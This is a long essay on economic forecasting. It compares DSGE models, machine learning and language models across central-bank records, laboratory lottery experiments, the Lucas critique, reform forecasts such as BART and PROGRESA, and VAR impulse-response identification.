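The years that Edge and Gürkaynak studied fall in the Great Moderation, the long calm in the US economy that began in the mid-1980s. They argue that forecasting ability in such a period is a poor way to judge models, because a central bank that does its job well removes the predictable part of inflation. A simple model shows how. Let π be next year's inflation, measured from the target:

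π = s − r + ε

Here s is the pressure on inflation that forecasters can already observe, r is the amount by which the central bank's response lowers inflation, and ε is whatever nobody could foresee. If the bank offsets a share φ of the pressure, then r = φs and

π = (1 − φ)s + ε

Suppose s and ε have the same variance. If the bank does nothing, the best forecast explains half the variance of inflation. If it offsets 80% of the pressure, the best forecast explains 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, and its RMSE is only 2% below that of a forecaster who always predicts the target. An economist who has measured s and r perfectly would then have almost the same record as one who understands nothing about inflation. Edge and Gürkaynak note that the poor inflation forecasts in their results are consistent with the DSGE model, which implies that inflation should be unpredictable under strong monetary policy,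 but that a wrong model could imply this too.

Policy can also make a sound forecast look bad. Suppose staff correctly predict 4% inflation if interest rates follow the path that markets expect. The bank then raises rates more than markets expected, and inflation comes in at 2.5%. The record will show an error of 1.5 points, although the forecast gave the bank good reason to raise rates.

### The record since the financial crisis

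The 2008 crisis exposed a gap in the Smets–Wouters model, which had no financial sector. In their 2013 handbook chapter *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide tested the model on real-time data against the Greenbook and the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters. They also gave it survey information, such as nowcasts and expected interest rates, to partly offset the lag in its data. A version that included lending frictions and used data on credit spreads compared well with the Blue Chip forecasts of the Great Recession. However, this test was done after the crisis, when economists already knew that the trouble had come from credit markets.

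*The New York Fed DSGE Model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the forecasts that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model had produced in real time since 2011. Before the pandemic, the model was about as accurate as private forecasters. Over the whole period, it remained broadly comparable for output growth but was less accurate for core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Most of that gap arose after the pandemic began. The comparison was demanding because the benchmarks were the average or median of many forecasters, in which individual mistakes partly cancel out.

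Forecasts described as "comparable" could still differ considerably in accuracy. Suppose the errors are normal and independent over time, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, as in the earlier calculation for the oil study. If the two RMSEs came out equal over twelve years, or 48 quarters, the 90% confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 10% below 1 to 11% above it for forecasts one quarter ahead. Forecasts a year ahead overlap, so twelve years contain only twelve independent observations, and the interval would run from 19% below 1 to 23% above it.

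The New York Fed's record has an advantage over most others because it keeps the model's forecast separate from the official one. The bank's economists publish the model's forecast every quarter, and Liberty Street Economics' *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast* (2026) describes it as an input to the staff's forecasting process, not an official forecast. At many other central banks, the published figure combines a structural model with staff judgement, so its errors do not show how accurate the model was on its own. The Czech National Bank's *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*, for example, covers forecasts that include expert adjustments made outside the model.

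### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The surge in inflation after the pandemic was the largest test of central bank models since DSGE models came into use. The Czech National Bank forecasts mainly with a DSGE model called g3+. In early 2025 its economists compared the bank's forecasts with those of financial market analysts and of two large language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* reports these RMSEs, in percentage points, for inflation one year ahead:

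| Forecaster | All 19 quarters | Stable inflation (2020 Q1–2021 Q1) | High inflation (2021 Q2–2023 Q1) | Return to target (2023 Q2–2024 Q3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core DSGE model | 5.48 | 0.79 | 8.41 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.28 | 1.09 | 7.94 | 1.81 |
| Market analysts | 6.63 | 0.96 | 9.99 | 2.31 |
| Grok 2 | 6.19 | 0.50 | 9.05 | 3.45 |

Eight quarters of high inflation account for 99% of the DSGE model's total squared error, so they alone determine the ranking in the overall column. In those quarters every forecaster missed by about 8 points or more. In the other eleven quarters the DSGE model's RMSE works out at about 0.65, against 1.5 for o1 and 1.8 for the analysts. Its typical error was only half a point as inflation fell from double figures. The model had no way to predict the shocks themselves, but by then they had already hit, and the forecast depended on how they would work through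 the economy, which a DSGE model describes.

The language models' scores need more caution than the others. The analysts and the bank made their forecasts at the time, while the bank's economists asked the language models to imagine themselves in each past quarter and ignore anything later. Both models came out in 2024, after most of the outcomes, and an instruction does not remove what a model learned in training. They evidently did not simply reproduce the actual outcomes, because they missed the surge. But if even some later information affected their forecasts, o1's overall lead of 4% over the DSGE model means little.

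Between 2021 and 2023, g3+ also had larger one-year-ahead errors than the models of the Bank of England, the ECB, Sweden's Riksbank and Norges Bank. Part of the difference may be due to higher inflation in the Czech Republic, where it peaked at about 18%, compared with about 11% in the euro area and the United Kingdom.

The ECB looked into the causes of its own errors. Most central bank forecasts are conditional, which means that they take the future path of energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates as given. After the event, staff can rerun the model with the true paths and split the error into two parts:

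total error = (outcome − forecast with true conditions) + (forecast with true conditions − original forecast)

If the original forecast was 2%, a rerun with the true conditions gives 5%, and inflation turned out to be 8%, then wrong assumptions explain three points of the error and the model explains the other three. *Still fit for purpose?* (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026), a post on the ECB's blog, reports that the models underestimated the inflation surge even with the true conditions, so unforeseen energy prices were only part of the explanation.

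They give two reasons. First, in a linear model, doubling a shock doubles its effect, but large rises in energy prices raised other prices more than proportionally, and even more so when inflation was already high. Second, firms passed on their costs more aggressively than in the past, and wages caught up unusually fast. Economists had estimated the equations largely on data from years of low inflation, which contained few examples of either pattern. According to ECB staff estimates, a 10% rise in energy and food prices raises core prices by 0.09% in the linear model and by 0.12% to 0.22% in a nonlinear one, depending on the state of the economy.

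A flexible learner trained on the same years of low inflation would have had no large energy shocks from which to estimate the missing nonlinearity, and a random forest could not have forecast inflation above the maximum in its training data. A structural model can instead derive the nonlinearity from economic theory. Firms change their prices more often when inflation is high, so a model in which firms choose when to change prices implies a stronger response to large shocks before any appear in the data. The ECB has built models of this kind to check its main projections.

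### A random forest against the Czech National Bank's economists

The most direct live comparison between machine learning and a central bank's economists comes from the Czech National Bank, which began adding machine learning to its estimates of current-quarter GDP growth in 2023 and has compared the results with its economists' forecasts ever since. Its governor, Aleš Michl, presented the comparison in a 2026 lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the average error was 0.22 percentage points for machine learning and 0.21 for the economists.

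The machine is a single random forest of 1,000 simple models, and it runs without human intervention. Its inputs include dozens of indicators that are available before official GDP, such as weekly electricity consumption and truck traffic. The economists had the same data on the same day, and they could combine all the bank's models with their own judgement. Neither side had hindsight, which makes this comparison fairer than any retrospective test. *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021) found that a random forest beat the bank's forecasts one step ahead, so the random forest's advantage was larger in that earlier study than in live use. However, the two comparisons cover different periods and forecasts.

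A gap of 0.01 points is very small, but so is the sample, since a test that began in 2023 covers at most 15 quarters. If the averages are RMSEs, and the errors behave as assumed for the New York Fed's record, the 90% interval for the machine's error runs from about 13% below the economists' error to 26% above it. The test also reveals little about forecasting skill if growth was steady, because a forecaster who predicted average growth every quarter might have had a small error too.

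It is also unclear how independent the two forecasts were. If the economists' models included the random forest, their other models and the staff's judgement improved on it by about 0.01 points. If they worked without it, two separate methods reached nearly the same accuracy, and averaging the two forecasts might be more accurate than using either alone. The encompassing test would distinguish these cases, but it requires the errors for each quarter.

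No structural model competed on its own in this test, and the task would not have suited one. Estimating growth in the current quarter mostly means measuring what has already happened, and data on truck traffic are more useful for that than a theory of how households save. Norges Bank also uses data-driven models for the nearest quarters. The Czech result is therefore good evidence that a black box can replace a team of economists in nowcasting GDP, but it provides no evidence about forecasts one to three years ahead, on which interest-rate decisions depend.

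Michl predicted that the machine would soon be better than the economists. For now, the bank's rule is that "the judge remains human".

### What central banks ask of their models

The official reviews that followed the forecast errors of 2021 to 2023 recommended changes other than abandoning structural models, a step that central banks might have taken if only accuracy mattered. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request and published his findings in April 2024. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters. He was more critical of the Bank's forecasting tools. The software was out of date, and COMPASS, the Bank's main DSGE model, had serious shortcomings that staff worked around with makeshift fixes and judgement. He recommended that the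 Bank replace or thoroughly overhaul COMPASS, rely less on a single central forecast, and publish alternative scenarios, which show what would happen to inflation and interest rates if, say, wage growth fell more slowly than expected.

The Bank committed to all twelve recommendations, and its May 2025 Monetary Policy Report included two scenarios alongside the central forecast. Work on the model has taken longer. When Alan Taylor complained about demand shocks that nobody had argued for, he was referring to forecasts viewed through COMPASS in 2026, two years after the review.

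Past accuracy is a poor guide to how well structural models handle scenarios. To estimate the effects of a closed shipping strait or a sudden tariff, a bank needs to know how a shock that may never have occurred before would spread. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst describe how the ECB did this in March 2026, when it faced a possible escalation of the conflict in the Middle East. Staff adjusted the strength of the response in the core models to the severity of each scenario, rather than simply scaling up the usual response to energy prices. They drew on evidence that costs pass through to prices more strongly when shocks are large and inflation is already high. This approach combines structure, estimation and judgement, and nobody can score it in the ordinary way because most scenarios never happen.

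In November 2024, the Czech National Bank published the first external review of its modelling, which consisted of three separate reviews with somewhat different recommendations (Hinge, 2025). Roman Šustek proposed keeping and upgrading g3+, the bank's core forecasting model. *Upgrading the Czech National Bank's Core Forecasting Model g3+* (Brázdik, Musil and colleagues, 2025) describes work on that model, and since January 2025 the bank has also been developing a semi-structural alternative. A semi-structural model has equations with an economic meaning, but its builders choose them partly for their fit to the data and do not derive all of them from the decisions of households and firms.

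The ECB's upgrade also divides the work among more models. The bank re-estimated its semi-structural model, ECB-BASE, on a longer sample so that energy costs feed into food and core prices more realistically, and gave its DSGE model a direct channel for oil prices. Bayesian VARs now forecast fuel, gas and electricity separately, because their prices diverged after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Staff use models with many kinds of household to work out who bears the burden of a rate rise. Machine learning is still used more narrowly, to gauge the risks around the inflation forecast. For estimating current growth, an ECB review (2025) found that simple regressions, factor models and VARs were still among the tools that central banks used most widely.

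Other central banks have made similar choices. A 2026 survey of 31 institutions, reported in Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, found that economists still preferred time-series and semi-structural models for forecasting, and that most economics departments now used machine learning or other AI alongside them. If these departments saved every model's raw forecast in each round, before anyone adjusted it, they would build the real-time record that is now missing, with forecasts from structural and machine learning models on the same dates and at the horizons that matter for policy.

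## Laboratory choices, new settings and changes of policy

Every quarter happens only once, so macroeconomists cannot observe how accurate the best possible forecast would have been. Experimenters can ask hundreds of people the same question, and the spread of the answers shows the lowest error any model can achieve if its only input is the question. Laboratory data also come from many separate experiments, so a researcher can fit a model in one setting and test it in another.

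### Completeness

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) used this feature of experiments to grade economic theories. One of its datasets contains 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who valued 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes each. Each answer is a certainty equivalent, the lowest sure payment that the student would prefer to the lottery. Someone who values a 50% chance of $10 at $3 dislikes risk, because the lottery pays $5 on average.

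In expected utility theory, people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability. Prospect Theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, also lets them distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. A lottery that pays z₁ with probability p, and z₂ otherwise, is then worth

w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂)

where, for gains, v(z) = zᵅ and

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

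With the values estimated from the Zurich data (δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525), a 10% chance gets a weight of 14% and a 90% chance gets a weight of 61%.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues compared both theories with a lookup table that has one row for each lottery and predicts the average answer in the training data. With about 160 training answers per row, that average is close to the best prediction anyone could make from the prizes and probabilities alone. As a baseline, they predicted that people value every lottery at its average payout. A theory's completeness is the share of the gap between the two that it closes:

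completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lookup table's error)

The out-of-sample mean squared errors were 103.81 for the baseline, 67.38 for Prospect Theory and 65.58 for the table. Prospect Theory reduced the baseline error by 36.43 and the table reduced it by 38.23, so Prospect Theory's completeness is 36.43/38.23, or 95%. Expected utility, with an error of 99.67, reached only 11%.

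No model with the same inputs could lower Prospect Theory's RMSE of 8.2 by much more than 1%, even though that figure is only a fifth below the baseline's 10.2. Better predictions would need new inputs, such as how the same student valued other lotteries.

Completeness varies widely from one theory and one kind of behaviour to another. In the following table, the figure for repeated play comes from a study that Liang describes, and the others from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues:

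| Behaviour | Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing two-outcome lotteries | Prospect Theory | 95% |
| Valuing two-outcome lotteries | Expected utility | 11% |
| First move in a new game, where one action is much the best reply to a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 97% |
| First move in a new game, where no action is always worse than another | Cognitive hierarchy | 68% |
| Making up "random" coin flips | Best of two models | 24% |
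| Playing the same game repeatedly | Learning from past payoffs | About 30% |

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of these less sophisticated players. In the games behind the 68% figure, it predicted the wrong action 49% of the time. In another set of games it was wrong 44% of the time, but it was no more complete because those players were easier to predict.

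The learning model's 30% came from a fault in the theory. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), whose work Liang summarises, examined which variables mattered most in a more accurate machine learning model and found that players sorted the available actions into two classes and tended not to repeat themselves within a class. When they added this habit to the learning model, it predicted as well as the best machine learning model.

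Liang also lists three-outcome lotteries and average cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among the problems where theory is nearly complete. Theory is far from complete for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for choices between pairs of lotteries. Nobody has yet found a rule that separates the two groups. Some of these studies use a machine learning algorithm as the benchmark because they have too few answers per question for a lookup table. If the algorithm also has too little data, the theory will look more complete than it is.

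### Restrictiveness

Prospect Theory could be 95% complete because it describes people correctly, or because its formula can bend to fit almost any answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate these explanations by fitting the theory to invented data. For the 25 Zurich lotteries with gains, they drew random certainty equivalents that met two conditions. Each value had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or better odds had to have a higher value. They fitted the theory to the invented values, recorded the error that remained, and repeated this 1,000 times. Then

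restrictiveness = average error of the theory's best fit / average error of the baseline

A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits invented data no better than the baseline does.

Prospect Theory scored 0.28, meaning that on average it left 28% of the baseline's error when fitted to random answers. Because it fit random answers this well, removing 95% of the error on the real answers is less impressive than it first appears. It still fit the real answers much better than the random ones, which is evidence in its favour. Disappointment Aversion, a rival theory in which people especially dislike outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent, scored 0.47 but was only 27% complete. It fit the real answers worse than the random ones, leaving 73% of the error on the former and 47% on the latter.

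An older measure, by the economist Reinhard Selten, was the share of possible datasets that a theory can match exactly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang use average error instead, and a small example shows why. Suppose a dataset consists of two outcomes between 0 and 1. One theory allows any pair in which the second outcome is higher. Another divides the possible pairs into a fine chessboard and allows only those on white squares. Each theory matches half of all datasets exactly, but every pair is on or near a white square, so the chessboard theory's average error is small. Its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first theory.

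The number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. Versions of the two lottery theories with one to three parameters ranged in restrictiveness from 0.28 to 0.92. In Prospect Theory, adding γ, which sets the curvature of the probability weights, improved completeness a lot and reduced restrictiveness only a little. Adding δ, which raises or lowers all the weights, improved completeness only a little and reduced restrictiveness a lot.

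Prospect Theory is more restrictive on complicated lotteries. Its restrictiveness score was 0.57 on lotteries with three outcomes and 0.83 on lotteries with six, so a good fit on six-outcome lotteries is stronger evidence that the theory is right. Some theories of games are also very restrictive. In one, which has a single parameter, players assume that their opponent chooses at random, and they usually pick the action with the highest expected payoff. This theory rules out most conceivable patterns of play, so its 73% completeness may be better evidence for it than 95% completeness on two-outcome lotteries is for Prospect Theory.

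Economists do not, however, consider every parameter value equally plausible. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, drew each theory's parameters from the range that earlier studies support, without fitting any to the Zurich answers. Prospect Theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, Disappointment Aversion kept 3%, and expected utility kept 85%, though its fitted completeness was already low. Measured this way, Prospect Theory was about as restrictive as Disappointment Aversion and far more complete. Its low score of 0.28 is therefore a fair criticism of the formula, but less so of the theory as economists use it.

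### Transfer to new settings

An economic theory or machine-learning model that fits one experiment may fail in the next. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured this with lottery valuations from 44 groups of subjects in 14 published papers. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers. The paper compared expected utility and Prospect Theory with a random forest and an RBF kernel regression.

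Andrews and colleagues fitted each method on nine tenths of a group's answers and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested on every answer. Both machine learning methods predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margins were small. Prospect Theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's 1.21 times.

They then fitted each method on one group and used it to predict another, for every possible pair. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the best result that any method could achieve with the new group's own answers:

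normalised transfer error = error on the new group / lowest error of any method fitted to the new group

A value of 1 means that no accuracy was lost in the move. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, the values ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for Prospect Theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods transferred almost perfectly in the easiest cases, but the forest's bad cases were much worse. Each range is a forecast interval for a group not yet studied. Its guaranteed coverage is 81%, not 90%, because 44 groups are too few to estimate the percentiles precisely. The guarantee assumes that the new group is a random draw from the same population of groups.

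The learners fell behind the theories when the lotteries changed, but not when the lotteries stayed nearly the same and only the people changed. Andrews and colleagues tested the second case on 30 of the groups, each from a different country, that had valued almost exactly the same 27 lotteries. The intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. People in different countries valued the lotteries differently, but this made prediction harder for theories and learners alike.

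An example from the paper explains why. Suppose the only training data are valuations of $3 for a 50% chance of $10. Expected utility fits them with one value of risk aversion, and a decision tree fits them by predicting $3 for every lottery. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both predictions are off by $1. A third group values a different lottery, which pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility applies the same risk aversion and predicts just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smaller prize.

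How the forest compares with Prospect Theory depends heavily on the range of lotteries in the training data. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When Andrews and colleagues trained on one of these three, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times Prospect Theory's. For all other training groups the ratio was about 1.4. Training on three groups at once also narrowed the gap. The forest and the kernel regression ran on default settings, but tuning those settings within the training group made transfer worse.

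A machine learning model trained on enough varied data may predict in new settings as well as a theory does. Macroeconomic forecasters rarely have such data, because they have only one history to learn from. A theory also has an advantage in new conditions only if it describes them correctly. Central banks' linear models underestimated the inflation of 2021 to 2023, which differed from the data used to estimate them, much as a new lottery differs from a decision tree's training data.

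### The Lucas critique

A change of policy creates new conditions because people who look ahead adjust to it. In 1976 Robert Lucas used this point to criticise the large forecasting models of the time, an argument economists call the Lucas critique.

Suppose that x is the interest rate, measured in points above its normal level, and y is the percentage by which home sales fall below normal. Buyers care about the rate that they expect next year:

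yₜ = 2 × (expected xₜ₊₁)

If 90% of any rise in rates has always remained a year later, buyers expect 0.9xₜ, and

yₜ = 2 × 0.9xₜ = 1.8xₜ

A learner trained on this history finds the coefficient 1.8 and forecasts home sales as well as any model could. Then the central bank starts to reverse its rate rises sooner, so that only half of a rise remains after a year. Once buyers understand the new policy,

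yₜ = 2 × 0.5xₜ = 1.0xₜ

After a rise of 3 points, the learner forecasts a 5.4% fall in sales, but sales actually fall 3%. More data from the old policy would not have helped, since they would only have confirmed the learner's estimate of a 1.8% fall per point. An economist who knows the first equation can replace 0.9 with 0.5 and forecast correctly before the new policy has produced any data.

This works only if the 2 is stable. If the new policy led buyers to choose different mortgages and the 2 fell to 1, the true coefficient would be 0.5 and the structural forecast of 1.0 would be wrong too. The structural model could even do worse than the learner. If buyers never looked ahead and only responded to today's rate with a strength of 1.8, the coefficient would stay at 1.8 after the reform and the learner would be right. The old data fit both accounts equally well because they contain only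 the product of the two numbers, so comparing forecasts made before the reform could not have settled which account was true.

Economists also can't safely assume in practice that parameters are stable, since Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that DSGE parameters drift. They must also know that the policy has changed, which is easy after an announcement, but otherwise the change has to be detected from data.

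Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested the critique on simulated economies. Neural networks and other learners trained on data from DSGE models matched the models' behaviour closely in normal conditions, with errors between 0.004 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 is roughly a variable's usual variation. After five-standard-deviation shocks, the most flexible learners' errors rose to between 3 and 4. Xu then trained the same learners on the same amount of data, this time generated under rare conditions and alternative policies. Where the new policy took the economy outside its usual range, this training data cut errors by a factor of 10 to 280. Where the policy narrowed that range, the original learners were already fairly accurate, as the forest was on familiar lotteries.

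The DSGE model generated every outcome, so it was correct by construction. The experiment is therefore evidence about learners, not about whether real DSGE models remain reliable after a change of policy. Xu also found, less favourably for structural modelling, that a linear approximation of the true model, the form many central banks use for forecasting, did not close the gap. If an approximation of the true model can fail far from normal conditions, a real model has even less protection, because its equations are themselves approximations.

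### Forecasts of real reforms

Andrews and colleagues note that their intervals could also cover forecasts of the effects of policy changes, but only with data on many reforms, each with a forecast made beforehand and an observed outcome. Only a few such cases are well documented.

The best known is the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), the railway that opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. The economist Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for work on such choices, described the test in ACCESS Magazine. Planners at the time used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them. Such models had little to offer on a form of transport that did not yet exist. McFadden modelled the individual traveller, who compares the cost, time and inconvenience of each option and has some personal tastes that nobody observes. If V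 is the average appeal of an option, calculated from these features, the probability of taking the train is

P(train) = e^V(train) / (e^V(car) + e^V(bus) + e^V(train))

The forecaster uses existing trips to estimate how much people care about cost and time, then works out V for the new train from its planned fares and timetable. If V is 1 for the car and 0 for the bus, 73% of people drive and 27% take the bus. A new train with V = −1 would attract 9% of travellers and leave 67% in cars and 24% on buses.

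McFadden's team surveyed travellers before BART opened and forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden admits that his team's forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. The formula may have contributed to the second error. In the example, the train takes 9% of car users and 9% of bus users, but a new railway probably takes a larger share of bus users. The team's errors evidently offset each other in the total, which might not happen with another railway.

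Forecasts of rail travel have usually been much worse. In a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten American rail projects, forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average (Transfers Magazine, 2019). *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) summarises a study that included 27 rail projects. The study found that passenger forecasts were too high for nine projects in ten, by an average of 106%, and were no more accurate than 30 years before.

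Most of these forecasts did not come from models like McFadden's, and planners who want a railway have a reason to make optimistic forecasts. McFadden detected some "boosterism" in the official BART figure. Still, models of individual choice became a standard tool of transport planning in the decades after BART, so one might have expected forecasts to improve somewhat by 2005.

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which paid poor families to keep their children in school, provided a cleaner test. The government introduced it as a randomised experiment, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing villages with and without the payments. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, modelled how parents decide about having children and sending them to school, and estimated the model without any data from after the programme began.

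Wolpin and Todd could estimate the effect of a school subsidy before any family had received it, because families already faced a similar trade-off. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages differ between villages. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos, its child could earn 300, and the school grant is 100. The family can have 1,100 pesos with the child in school or 1,300 with the child at work. A family with an income of 1,100, a child's wage of 200 and no grant faces the same choice. If the two families have the same preferences, the second family's behaviour predicts how the first will respond to the grant. Wolpin and Todd's model is more elaborate, because parents in it also plan for later years, but it uses the same variation in wages.

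Wolpin and Todd report that the model's predictions tracked the effects measured in the experiment. They also used the model to design a different payment schedule, which they calculated would raise school attendance more at a similar cost. An experiment on the existing schedule cannot show what a different one would do, but nobody has checked this calculation against actual outcomes, as Wolpin and Todd did with the main prediction.

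It is harder to carry a forecast to another country. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, used the Mexican experiment, together with data on Moroccan families who received no payments, to recommend which children in Morocco should get cash transfers. They then used a randomised experiment in Morocco to calculate how much good each recommendation would have done, allowing for its cost. The four methods were:

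| Method | Result in Morocco |
|---|---|
| Apply the average Mexican effect for children of the same age and sex | Among the best two |
| Random forest that estimates how the effect varies between children | Worse, because it learned differences specific to Mexico |
| Structural model of a single decision, with a flexible component | Worse, because the flexible component overfitted |
| Structural model of decisions over several years, with a fixed form | Among the best two |

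The results are more mixed than Liang suggests in citing this work as evidence that structural models give better recommendations in new places than black boxes do. One structural model did well and the other did not, and a table of averages by age and sex did as well as the better model. Gechter and colleagues call the results preliminary because they cover only one pair of countries, although the team had data on seven programmes.

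The programmes also differ. *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023) compares cash transfers in Mexico, Indonesia, Morocco, Ecuador and Kenya. The Mexican payments depended on school attendance, the Moroccan programme used a nudge instead of a strict condition, and the payments in Kenya and Ecuador had no conditions. School systems and delivery methods varied too, in ways that no model could cover explicitly. A model in which parents respond to a condition may be correct for Mexico but misdescribe the programme in Morocco.

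Even a good model of choice can forecast poorly if its inputs are wrong. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast how families in Boston would choose schools after a reform that took effect in 2014 and changed which schools each family could apply to. When they later compared the forecasts with the outcomes, a simple rule of thumb did as well as their structural models for one of the two school grades they examined. Much of the error came from a separate forecast of who would apply. When they used the actual applicants instead of the predicted ones, the structural models were more accurate than the rule of thumb.

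## Impulse responses: what they add and what they assume

A forecast of a reform's effects compares the future with and without the reform. An impulse response makes the same comparison for a single shock, such as a surprise rise in interest rates or a sudden loss of oil supply. A central bank that forecasts 4% inflation can use an impulse response to estimate how much and how quickly a rate rise would lower inflation, which the forecast alone does not show.

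Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025), in *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, define an impulse response as the difference between two forecasts that are identical except that one includes a shock at the start. Any forecasting model can produce both forecasts once someone has specified the shock's immediate effects, but specifying them is most of the difficulty.

### A worked example

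Consider a quarterly VAR of output growth (g) and inflation (π), both in percentage points above their averages:

gₜ = 0.5gₜ₋₁ + 0.1πₜ₋₁ + u₁ₜ

πₜ = 0.2gₜ₋₁ + 0.6πₜ₋₁ + u₂ₜ

The errors each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. When growth comes in one point above its forecast, inflation therefore comes in half a point above its own forecast on average. Last quarter, growth was 2 points above average and inflation was 1 point above. Suppose that a shock this quarter adds 1 point to growth and 0.5 points to inflation. The forecasts with and without it are:

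| Quarter | Growth, no shock | Growth, shock | Difference | Inflation, no shock | Inflation, shock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This quarter | 1.100 | 2.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| Next quarter | 0.650 | 1.200 | 0.550 | 0.820 | 1.320 | 0.500 |
| The quarter after | 0.407 | 0.732 | 0.325 | 0.622 | 1.032 | 0.410 |

The differences are the impulse responses. Inflation rises by 0.5 points at once, is still 0.5 points higher a quarter later, and then starts to return to its old path. Because the model is linear, the starting values cancel out, so the differences would be the same in a boom or a slump. The effects are also proportional to the shock, so reversing the shock's sign reverses the effects.

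### One set of forecasts, many sets of responses

The immediate 0.5-point rise in inflation came from an identifying assumption. The example put growth first in the order, so a growth shock can move inflation within the quarter, but an inflation shock cannot move growth until the next quarter. The growth shock therefore accounts for all the correlation between the two errors. A Cholesky decomposition imposes this assumption by computing the only lower triangular B with a positive diagonal that satisfies BB′ = Σ.

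If inflation is ordered first instead, a growth shock of typical size raises growth by 0.87 points and, by assumption, leaves inflation unchanged in the same quarter. Inflation rises by only 0.2 × 0.87, or about 0.17 points, a quarter later. The two orderings give identical forecasts, but an economist who orders growth first would warn of an inflation problem straight away, while one who orders inflation first would see a small and delayed effect.

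This holds for every possible way of defining the shocks. Let Q be any rotation, meaning a matrix with QQ′ = I. Replace B by BQ and the shocks εₜ by Q′εₜ. The errors do not change, because

(BQ)(Q′εₜ) = Bεₜ = uₜ

The new shocks are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and (BQ)(BQ)′ = BB′ = Σ. The forecast Πʰyₜ does not contain B, and neither does the variance of its error:

Σ + ΠΣΠ′ + … + Πʰ⁻¹Σ(Πʰ⁻¹)′

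Every rotation therefore gives the same forecast with the same margin of error, so comparing RMSEs cannot show which rotation is right, however many decades the comparison covers. But the responses after h quarters are the columns of ΠʰBQ, which change with Q. In the example, rotating by an angle θ makes the immediate effect of the first shock cos θ on growth and cos(θ − 60°) on inflation. At θ = 0 these are the growth-first figures, 1 and 0.5. At θ = −60° the same shock raises growth by 0.5 and lowers inflation by 0.5.

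However, Gouriéroux and Lee (2025) explain in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* that the pattern of extreme values does reveal B, apart from the scale and order of the shocks, if the shocks are independent and at most one is normally distributed. An economist still has to decide which of the recovered shocks to call demand.

The other qualification, from Pfarrhofer and Stelzer, is that estimating a model directly in its structural form can unintentionally make the results depend on the order of the variables. This can happen in a TVP-SVAR whose triangular matrix drifts over time, because the assumptions about drift apply to the triangular form. Two orderings may then give slightly different forecasts, but the gap comes from how the researcher modelled drift and is not evidence about causes.

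### Ordering, signs and outside instruments

An SVAR with n variables needs n(n − 1)/2 assumptions to fix B completely, and economists get them in several ways.

An ordering assumes that some variables respond to a shock only after a delay. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer, who study a financial shock in the United States, put slow-moving variables such as output first, then the excess bond premium (the part of the extra yield on corporate bonds that default risk does not explain), and then fast-moving financial variables such as share prices. A financial shock can therefore move share prices immediately but output only from the next quarter. Such a delay is more plausible when the period between observations is shorter. For the prices of two assets that both trade all day, no ordering is plausible even in monthly data.

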